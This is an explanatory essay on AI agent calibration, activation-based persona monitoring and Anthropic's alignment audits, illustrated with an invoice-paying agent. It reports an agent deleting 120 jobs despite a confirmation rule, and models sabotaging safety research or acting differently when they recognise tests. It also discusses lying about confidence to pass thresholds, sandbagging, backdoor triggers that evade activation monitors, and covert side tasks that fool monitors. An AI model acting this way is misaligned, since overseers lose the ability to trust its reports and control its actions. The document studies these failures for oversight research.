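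Isotonic regression's weak effect is unsurprising, because it never reverses the order of two cases. It can correct exaggerated confidence, but it can't make an agent more doubtful about its failures than about its successes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows this with GPT-5.2-Codex, which predicted 73% success for code changes that worked 35% of the time. Another order-preserving correction cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a correction can't raise the agent's AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates successes from failures and was only 0.58. An agent that states about 35% for nearly everything never passes a 95% threshold, so the gate prevents harm by stopping all the work.

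TrustBench's judge causes two more problems. A wrong answer that the judge, Llama 3.2, scores highly raises the curve just as a right one does. The judge also scores informativeness and consistency, so a calibrated value of 0.95 isn't a probability of success, and an operator can't compare it with C/(B + C).

Unlike Zabolotnii's mandatory conditions, the combined score also lets high confidence make up for weaker evidence. With a hypothetical cut-off of 0.7, an action with a calibrated confidence of 0.5 needs a runtime score of 0.79 to pass, while one with a confidence of 1 needs only 0.57.

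### How well recent models judge their own work

Sánchez also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With only the relevant documents in the folder, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but got 82.9% right. If each answer had been an action with B = 1 and C = 19, acting on all of them would have lost about 2.4 units per action. An audit found that the grading sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably somewhat smaller.

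Calibration error varies by model in both size and direction. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 percentage points and another model by 59.6. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5's stated confidence averaged 14.9% and its accuracy was 16.9%, so it was slightly underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence was 43% and its accuracy was 5%.

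Models can also have some idea of which very hard problems they can solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. An audit excluded 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that if you pair a conjecture it resolved with one it didn't, it had given the resolved one the higher probability about 71% of the time.

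Older models did worse on some simple tests. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 of them four-option questions. Guessing with a stated confidence of 25% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer's 0.105.

Estimating success is harder for agents, whose tasks usually take many steps. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 points on an easier benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have received by predicting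 its overall success rate, 72.8%, for every task.

A model's confidence partway through a long task is a poor guide to the outcome. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence after every step of difficult research tasks. The average AUROC was a good 0.85 at the end but no higher than 0.60 halfway through, probably because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one benchmark, they did so at least once in 87% of runs and 8.5 times per run on average, so their confidence halfway through often concerned a search they later dropped.

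An operator can use an agent's final confidence to decide whether to accept a research answer, but that confidence comes too late if the agent has already made an irreversible payment. Training may provide an earlier signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a reliable one after training agents' confidence at each step against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule.

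In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied a simpler statement of confidence, a coding agent's report that its work is done. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, in which each request started from the code left by the previous one. Even the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, failed hidden tests on 16% of its requests. The agents received no feedback, so they kept building on the faulty code, and after a failure the next request failed about twice as often.

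Cuadron and Gupta then asked all ten models to judge whether finished code was correct. Half of the code was wrong, and the models judged correctly 53% of the time. Seven of them, including the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Telling an agent each time a request failed verification, and letting it try one repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

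### Calibration when the inputs change

A system that is calibrated on one mix of cases can be miscalibrated on another, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent always states 90% confidence. It is right on 98% of bills from regular suppliers and 58% of bills from new ones. If 80% of the bills come from regular suppliers, it is right on 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90% of bills overall and is perfectly calibrated. If new suppliers grow to half of the bills, accuracy falls to 78% while the agent still states 90%. Someone sending forged bills can cause such a shift on purpose.

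In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, every model predicted a lower success rate for itself on the harder benchmark, but the predictions fell by less than the actual rate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared models that look for false or unsupported statements in text. Among the specialised models it tested, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%. A company that buys a well-calibrated model should therefore still measure calibration on its own data, such as invoices.

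A model's calibration also depends on the question. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated at its highest confidence level when filling gaps in proofs. But *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that the model was overconfident when predicting whether it would refuse a request, and made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level.

TrustBench's plug-ins also did worse outside the domains for which Sharma and colleagues had calibrated them, with harm rates rising by 25–35% in relative terms. If that increase applies to the 10–13% of harmful actions that got through before, about 13–18% would get through, so TrustBench would still stop most of them. The test changed the runtime checks as well as the confidence curve, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from lost calibration. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* reports that its method keeps its benefits across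 tasks and domains without retraining. An operator could test that claim on just a few hundred of its own cases before relying on the method.

### Accurate beliefs and bad aims

Calibration measures whether stated probabilities match outcomes on a defined question, so a well-calibrated system may still have bad aims. For example, an agent might divert some of a company's payments to a thief. When asked how likely a payment is to reach the account on the order, it says 97%, and 97% of such payments do. The agent is calibrated on that question, but the company needed to know whether it owed the money.

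Asking the right question helps only if the agent answers truthfully. An agent that knows a bill is forged can still state 99% confidence in it, and a few such lies barely affect its calibration score. Five lies among 10,000 statements change the ECE by at most 0.0005. Requiring a minimum confidence for payments can also give the agent a reason to lie. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent optimizing only its score does best by reporting its true confidence, but an agent trying to get a payment approved does better by reporting whatever passes the threshold. Developers try to measure separately whether a model says what it believes, using honesty scores in their system cards (reports on new models).

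Better self-knowledge can make a badly motivated system more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. To hit a chosen score, the model has to know which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, perhaps by enough for evaluators to notice, while a calibrated one could hit it. The same self-knowledge would help a system try to evade oversight only when it is likely to succeed.

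### Why low and high confidence deserve different treatment

Under Zabolotnii's policy, low confidence may reduce an agent's authority, but high confidence doesn't exempt it from any check. This policy fits this evidence well. The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If an agent is needlessly doubtful, a reviewer loses a few minutes, but if it is wrongly certain and the company has skipped a check, the company loses C.

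Sánchez's results with buried documents show how much the first half of the policy can achieve. Suppose a person reviews every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. For Fable 5, the person would review 37 of the 118 answers in the table above and see 14 of its 23 errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the person would review only 5 of 123 answers. Four of those five are wrong, so the warnings are useful, but another 22 errors are among the unreviewed answers, where its average stated confidence was 98.4%. The company's ordinary checks have to catch those errors. Under this policy, an agent that exaggerates its confidence can avoid the extra review but still has to go through the ordinary checks.

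Confidence can also help people decide which work to sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* divides outputs into groups by stated confidence, has people check some from each group, and estimates accuracy from the results instead of treating stated confidence as the probability that an output is correct. The invoice company could do this every month, including for payments with a stated confidence of 99%. If about 60 randomly chosen payments from that group contain no error, the 3/n rule puts the group's error rate below 5%, which just meets the 0.95 threshold. A payment with C far above 19 would need a much larger sample.

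## Reading a model's character from its internal activations

An agent can lie about its confidence, but someone with access to the underlying model can also examine its activations while it handles a bill. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to turn activations into a score for a character trait such as malice. A developer can track that score through a conversation or a training run.

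### From examples of a trait to a number

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one for malice, a developer goes through four steps:

1. From a description of the trait, have a language model write opposing instructions, some asking for malicious answers and some for harmless ones.
2. Put the same questions to the target model under both kinds of instruction.
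3. At one layer of the network, average the activations over the malicious answers to get a⁺, and over the harmless answers to get a⁻.
4. Subtract: v = a⁺ − a⁻.

The developer can then score new text by projecting its activations h onto v:

s = (h · v) / |v|.

Here h · v means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose the malicious answers average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2). Then v is (3, 4), with length 5. A new answer at (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 4.8. The harmless average scores 2.8 and the malicious average 7.8, so the new answer lies 40% of the way from harmless to malicious. An answer at (8, 0) also scores 4.8, although its activations are different, because the projection doesn't measure differences at right angles to v.

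Anthropic's researchers tested the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination, and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. In one experiment, they wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and took the reading before the model began its reply. The reading tended to be higher before replies that showed the trait, so a monitor could in principle block a bad answer before the model writes it.

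This was a fairly easy test because the prompts were deliberately different, and a person who read a prompt asking for malice could have made the same forecast. Such a forecast is more useful as a warning when the prompt looks ordinary.

### Pushing a model along the direction

A correlation doesn't show that the direction affects behaviour. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes, so that h becomes h + αv. The model began to talk about unethical acts when Anthropic's researchers steered it with the malice vector, and it made things up when they used the hallucination vector. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a model's scores on a personality questionnaire rose almost in proportion to α, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. Anthropic also steers models to suppress their awareness of being tested, as the next section explains.

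After fine-tuning had given a model unwanted traits, steering it by subtracting the corresponding vectors reversed the change but lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Adding the vectors *during* fine-tuning worked better. This reduced the pressure from the training data to shift the model toward those traits, and the model kept its good behaviour with little or no loss on MMLU.

These experiments show that enough of v can produce the trait, but not that the model relies on v whenever it misbehaves, so a low reading can't rule out misbehaviour. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models and caution that a vector that works may not be the only or complete representation of a trait. They didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, which would show how much of the effect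 comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

A strong push along the direction doesn't determine what the model will do either. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce malicious examples, so Zeng and colleagues couldn't calculate a⁺ from it. They extracted a malice vector from a fine-tuned version that complied, then added it to the original model. At the most effective setting, a judge gave the answers an average malice score of 62 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44. Some answers were malicious and others were refusals. In some, the model's reasoning moved towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

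### Predictions about new training runs

Persona vectors can help predict how training data will change a model's character, including effects that a text filter misses. Anthropic's researchers took a large set of real conversations and estimated how far training on each one would move a model along a trait's vector. They trained models on the conversations with the highest estimates, those with the lowest, and a random selection. The conversations with the highest estimates for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models. This pattern held even after a language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait.

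Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested activation readings as a monitor during training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful data, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a persona vector might detect this because fine-tuning can amount to adding a constant vector to the activations. If that vector points along the malice direction, the training works like steering the model toward malice.

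Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models and paused every ten steps to take readings on 115 neutral prompts. They tested each model's behaviour at the same points and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. To turn readings into predictions, they fitted a formula for each model on four datasets, then tried it on three others:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) |
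|---|---|---|
| One malice persona vector | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Seven trait directions | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Size of the change in activations, ignoring direction | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Training loss | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

The seven directions were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. The single vector missed almost as few dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions did, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, about 4% of its alarms would be real, compared with 33% for the seven directions.

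The researchers also checked that the seven-trait monitor wasn't just responding to any training. They trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or safe answers. In one model, training on the safe answers moved the readings 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. But across all four models, the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, because it used the pattern across the seven traits as well as the size of the change.

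The monitor was less good at forecasting. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is mainly a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

Comparisons over time also require a fixed scale. Nghiem and colleagues extracted their directions once, before fine-tuning. This keeps the coordinates the same but assumes the directions keep their meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this assumption some support, since vectors taken from early stages of a model's training still steered the finished model.

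### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers only a trait that someone has thought to name. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead looked for the main way a model's possible characters differ. They instructed three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers for each. After removing answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role and searched for the direction along which these averages varied most.

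The result was similar in all three models. Roles such as consultant, reviewer and analyst were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The model's default persona, the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to play, was near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all roles that the model had fully adopted. A higher projection onto this axis means the model is closer to its default persona.

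To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The readings stayed in the assistant range when users asked for help with coding or writing. They fell much further when users talked about emotional problems or AI consciousness. Asking for a checklist kept a model near its default, while insisting that it stop hiding behind its training moved it away.

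The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reading, but only 10% of the variation in how much the reading changed. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position (in the notation of the first section, xₜ₊₁ depends mainly on uₜ). The reading describes the model's present condition, so an operator has to take it at every turn. A reassuring value on one turn is weak evidence about the next if the user changes the subject.

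Lu and colleagues also tested whether the reading predicts harm. They combined roles with harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. More assistant-like readings on the first turn were associated with lower rates of harmful answers on the second. The correlations were between −0.39 and −0.52, so the reading explained 15–27% of the variation. The role instruction stayed in place for both turns, so it may have caused both the low readings and the harmful answers.

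Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end. Further away, how often they occurred depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Two characters can therefore have the same projection, like the points (4, 3) and (8, 0) in the earlier example, and still differ in a way that matters.

The finding that coding keeps a model in character may not extend to agents. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations after long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Summarising the session to save space didn't reliably reset the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did. The study judged the models' answers rather than their activations, so it doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' readings. But it does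 mean an operator can't assume an invoice agent will stay in character just because its work is technical.

### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop models from moving too far. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. The formula had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once, eight of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

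Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks. A 60% cut from success rates in that range would still leave 26–35% of the attacks successful. They chose the layers and threshold that worked best on these attacks and benchmarks, so capping may work somewhat less well on new ones. They also replayed several separate conversations, including one in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions, and the capped model answered more cautiously.

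The best threshold was close to the default persona's own average. Capping therefore adjusts many ordinary answers as well as extreme ones. The benchmarks covered instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, but not creative writing. Because requests for a distinctive voice also move models away from the assistant end, that is where I would expect—

if anywhere—a loss of quality.

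### A represented concept is not an intention

An agent that checks invoices for fraud has to represent fraud to recognise it. A high reading on a "fraud" direction could therefore mean that the agent is planning a fraud, has just found one or is reading a news story about one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare readings from agents that commit fraud with readings from agents that only encounter it.

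Some of this information seems to be present in activations. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined finer components of activations, called features, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Features linked to the assistant were active 74% of the time on average in the model's default mode and 56% when it played a role, but they were absent when it wrote a story. The model's activations therefore differ between playing a villain and writing about one, though a measure of malice alone might be high in both cases.

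A monitor that checks only for malice could also miss some misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, describes a model that proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". The label doesn't show that the model felt guilt, and a model may represent an action as wrong whether it is about to take it or reject it.

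The name of a vector can suggest more than its examples justify. Zeng and colleagues elicited "trustworthiness", one of their 53 traits, with questions that a patient might ask a clinician. Both models already scored high on it. But a language model assigned those scores by reading the answers, so they measure how trustworthy the models sounded in that role and are no evidence about whether either could safely pay invoices.

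Covert forms of a trait are even harder to detect, because the method starts from overt examples. An agent that quietly diverts small payments while writing polite emails may have little in common with a model that announces its wish to cause suffering. A trait can also stay dormant. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to act maliciously only after a trigger phrase, and the malice reading stayed near its baseline until the trigger appeared. A normal reading on watched payments might therefore be no more informative than a clean record for the conditional agent, which pays correctly only when observed.

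### Moving a monitor to another model or task

A threshold that works on one model can fail completely on another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their seven-trait monitor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint, compared with 16.4% after they refitted it on that model's own data. The monitor transferred well to Phi-4, another large model, so an operator can't tell in advance whether recalibration is necessary.

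The monitor's accuracy also depends on the training method. It was calibrated on runs that trained only a small set of added weights. On runs that updated all the weights, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones, because the old threshold no longer fit. It also failed on models that were misaligned from the start, and recalibration didn't fix this. The monitor measures change from a starting point, so using it requires other evidence that the starting point was good.

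Calibration also requires examples of the behaviour the operator wants to catch. When the researchers left out the harmful-advice datasets and the only other dataset that had made all four models misaligned, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

Companies that want to monitor live systems face similar problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers trained on activations, struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, both common for agents. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes easier to transfer by describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. This raised a probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 when the probe was moved from one set of maths problems to another. When the model changed as well, the AUROC was still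 0.70. The method made almost no difference on another task.

Researchers can avoid a fixed threshold by looking only at the most extreme readings. The summary of Anthropic's system card describes software that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. Reviewers found cases of manipulation and bypassed security this way. But such a rule flags the highest readings even if nothing is wrong, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

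The invoice company probably can't take any of these readings itself. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) points out that persona vectors require access to a model's weights or hidden states, which customers of closed models don't have. The provider could take the readings for them. But it would need examples of agents mishandling payments to set a threshold, and it would need to run new checks each time it replaced the model. It would also have to disclose whether it had trained the model against the same readings, since training can change what they mean (discussed in a later section).

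## Anthropic's alignment audit scores and what they predict

Customers of a closed model can read its provider's reports on how it behaves, even though they can't inspect its activations. Anthropic tests each new Claude model with an automated behavioural audit, in which other language models put it in thousands of simulated situations and grade what it does. It publishes the scores in its system cards. If the scores predict how a model will behave in use, the invoice company could use them to choose a model for its agent.

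### From a scenario to a score

Anthropic introduced the auditing agent in its system card for Claude 4 and in 2025 also used it on OpenAI's models. It found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, but all of them did something concerning in the simulated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, describes a later version of the audit. It has four steps:

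1. Scenario: Anthropic keeps a list of about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine work with simulated users.
2. Investigation: an investigator model takes a description and probes the tested model. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. One session can contain dozens of conversations.
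3. Judgement: a separate judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, from cooperation with fraud to condescension.
4. Averaging: Anthropic runs each scenario twice, which gives about 3,200 sessions per model, and averages the scores on each dimension. It shows the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are better for bad behaviour. In some sessions, the tested model operates a real computer in an isolated environment. Anthropic also starts some sessions from its staff's work with Claude, including 163 that offered an especially good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety research.

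In one published session, a user has told Opus 5 to clean up a batch of jobs. When the session resumes, a system message reminds the model that any deletion needs the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The model repeats this rule in its reasoning, but decides that the earlier request counts as confirmation and deletes all 120 jobs without asking.

Anthropic uses this session to illustrate a dimension called "ignoring explicit constraints". The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so the same session also gets scores for reckless tool use, fraud and help with chemical weapons, where it would presumably get a 1.

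Suppose the judge gives the deletion a 7 for ignoring constraints. If 160 of the 3,200 sessions score 7 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.3. It would also be 1.3 if 960 sessions scored 2, or if about 107 scored 10, with the rest still at 1. Like Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, the average doesn't distinguish many trivial lapses from a few severe ones. With 160 sessions at 7, the 95% interval would be about ±0.05. That interval accounts for chance variation between sessions, but not for any difference between the scenarios and the operator's own work.

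Scoring every transcript on nearly every measure also compresses average scores into a narrow range. If 2% of scenarios gave a model the chance to help with weapons, a model that helped as much as possible every time would average only 1.18. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

### The scores from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

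Anthropic's current models, from least to most capable, are Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. Fable is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, the broadest dimension, and about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse. It did better than earlier models on almost every safety measure.

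Anthropic then found Opus 4.8 broadly level with Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic (2026) placed Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. At the end of June, Anthropic placed Sonnet 5 below the recent Opus and Mythos models. In July, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far.

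Anthropic has changed the audit since June, which makes the apparently steady progress in the scores harder to interpret. For Opus 4.8, it ran about 2,600 sessions, with Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training as investigators. For Opus 5, it ran about 3,200, replaced the Opus 4.7 investigator with a similar version of Opus 4.8, used Mythos 5 as the judge and added two dimensions of concerning behaviour. For Opus 5.5, it broadened its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. A stricter judge or a more persistent investigator can raise every model's score, so scores from different cards may differ even if the models behave the same way.

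Anthropic gets around this by retesting some older models alongside each new one. Those comparisons are fair, but they cover only the retested models. Anthropic names three models that Opus 5 surpassed, but Mythos Preview, which came out slightly ahead of Mythos 5 in June, isn't one of them. Opus 5 may well be better than Mythos Preview too, but readers can't establish that by combining results from the two cards.

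### Why the best-aligned model can carry the most risk

*Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release by a significant margin. Anthropic also judged in the card that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compares this to mountaineering, where clients hire a more skilled guide for more dangerous climbs.

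A simple formula shows how both statements can be true:

expected harm = opportunities × propensity × harm per act.

Propensity is the chance that the model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The number of opportunities measures exposure, which is how much work and access people give the model. Harm per act depends largely on capability, since a more capable model can do more damage and hide it better.

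For example, suppose an old model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, does a million tasks, and causes one unit of harm each time it misbehaves. The expected harm is 100 units. Its successor misbehaves in one task out of 50,000, but people trust it with five million tasks, and each lapse causes ten units of harm because it works on more important systems. The expected harm is 1,000 units, although the successor misbehaves one-fifth as often.

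The audit gives information only about a model's propensities in the audit's own scenarios. Anthropic measures one relevant capability separately with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete both an ordinary task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 5 succeeded about 4–5% of the time, more than earlier Opus models but well below Mythos Preview. In a similar test in realistic software environments, its rate was below 1%. Anthropic acknowledges that if a model became too good at such tasks, the company could no longer trust its behavioural evidence about alignment, including the audit.

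The Opus 5 card describes a case where the system with the worse audit score may be the safer one. When safety classifiers detect certain risky requests, they can pass them from Opus 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran about 1,000 audit sessions with this fallback switched on, and the combined system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several dimensions because the older model is less aligned. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less able to help a malicious user, and the company was probably right to deploy it.

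### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic expresses its overall judgement of alignment risk in words. It rated Opus 5's risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", according to *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The summary of the Mythos 5 card originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to "very low", to match the detailed section.

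On 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It kept that rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and again in November for Mythos 5.2, as the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the audit scores improved while the risk rating got worse.

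Anthropic attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Uncertainty alone can raise a risk estimate. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 if its tests are sound and 1 in 100 if they have missed something important. If it is 99% sure the tests are sound, the overall chance is about 1 in 9,000. If an unexpected incident lowers its confidence to 95%, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000, even if its newest model scores better than the previous one on every test.

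Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the argument behind the rating. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. A better audit score strengthens only part of this argument, because the alignment assessment, which includes the audit, is used most directly as one of four arguments for the claim that the models don't have severe unnoticed misalignment.

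Outsiders have checked some of this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument, but they call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic also lists METR among the organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release, but METR (2026) tested whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

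The review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* calls Anthropic's risk judgements "a function of vibes", though it tentatively agrees with "low". The complaint is fair when applied to the step from evidence to label, because a reader can follow the eight claims and still not know how much worse the evidence would have to be for the risk to become "moderate". The label also concerns catastrophic harm, so it doesn't indicate how often an agent will pay a forged invoice.

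### Whether the model knows that it is in a test

All of these scores come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and their methods for measuring it give very different results.

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its output or chain of thought that it might be in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, Opus 4.8 mentioned this possibility in 26.3% of cases. In July, Opus 5 did so in 9.8%. The institute had made its scenarios more realistic in the meantime and thinks this is the main reason for the low rate, so the drop doesn't show that newer models are less suspicious. The count also depends on how a model words its responses. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*,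 Mythos Preview scored about 30% higher on evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6, mainly because it phrased its refusals differently.

Another method is to ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.8 card that this model answered correctly 79% of the time in the institute's experiment, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In July, the institute repeated the experiment with prompts that better elicited this ability, and the same Opus 4.8 model reached 86%. The 79% was therefore an underestimate, and 86% may be one too.

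The table below shows these July results, which Anthropic reprinted in the Opus 5 card, and the results of another test. In that test, the institute gave each model the record of a job in which the model had already begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often it actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | Told tests from real use | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
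| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 was the best at recognising tests and behaved best. The table doesn't show whether it is better aligned or whether it recognised the sabotage scenario and acted accordingly. Recognising tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because Mythos 5 had the second-highest accuracy and by far the worst sabotage rate. Its rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had found the two models roughly comparable overall.

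The accuracy figures measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. The models compared pairs of transcripts, which is easier than noticing unprompted that a single conversation is a test. Some models may also have used the stakes as a shortcut, since they are higher in the institute's scenarios than in most real work. The institute concludes that it can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in real use.

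Researchers can also look for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. For its recent models, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools examine the activations behind each audit transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

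Opus 5 was less likely than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 to say during the audit that it was being tested, and Anthropic says it doesn't know why. But the internal readings suggest that awareness of a test influenced its choices in about a third of the transcripts. Someone who counted only these statements would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The internal readings could also be wrong, because one model has to interpret them and another has to decide whether they explain a choice.

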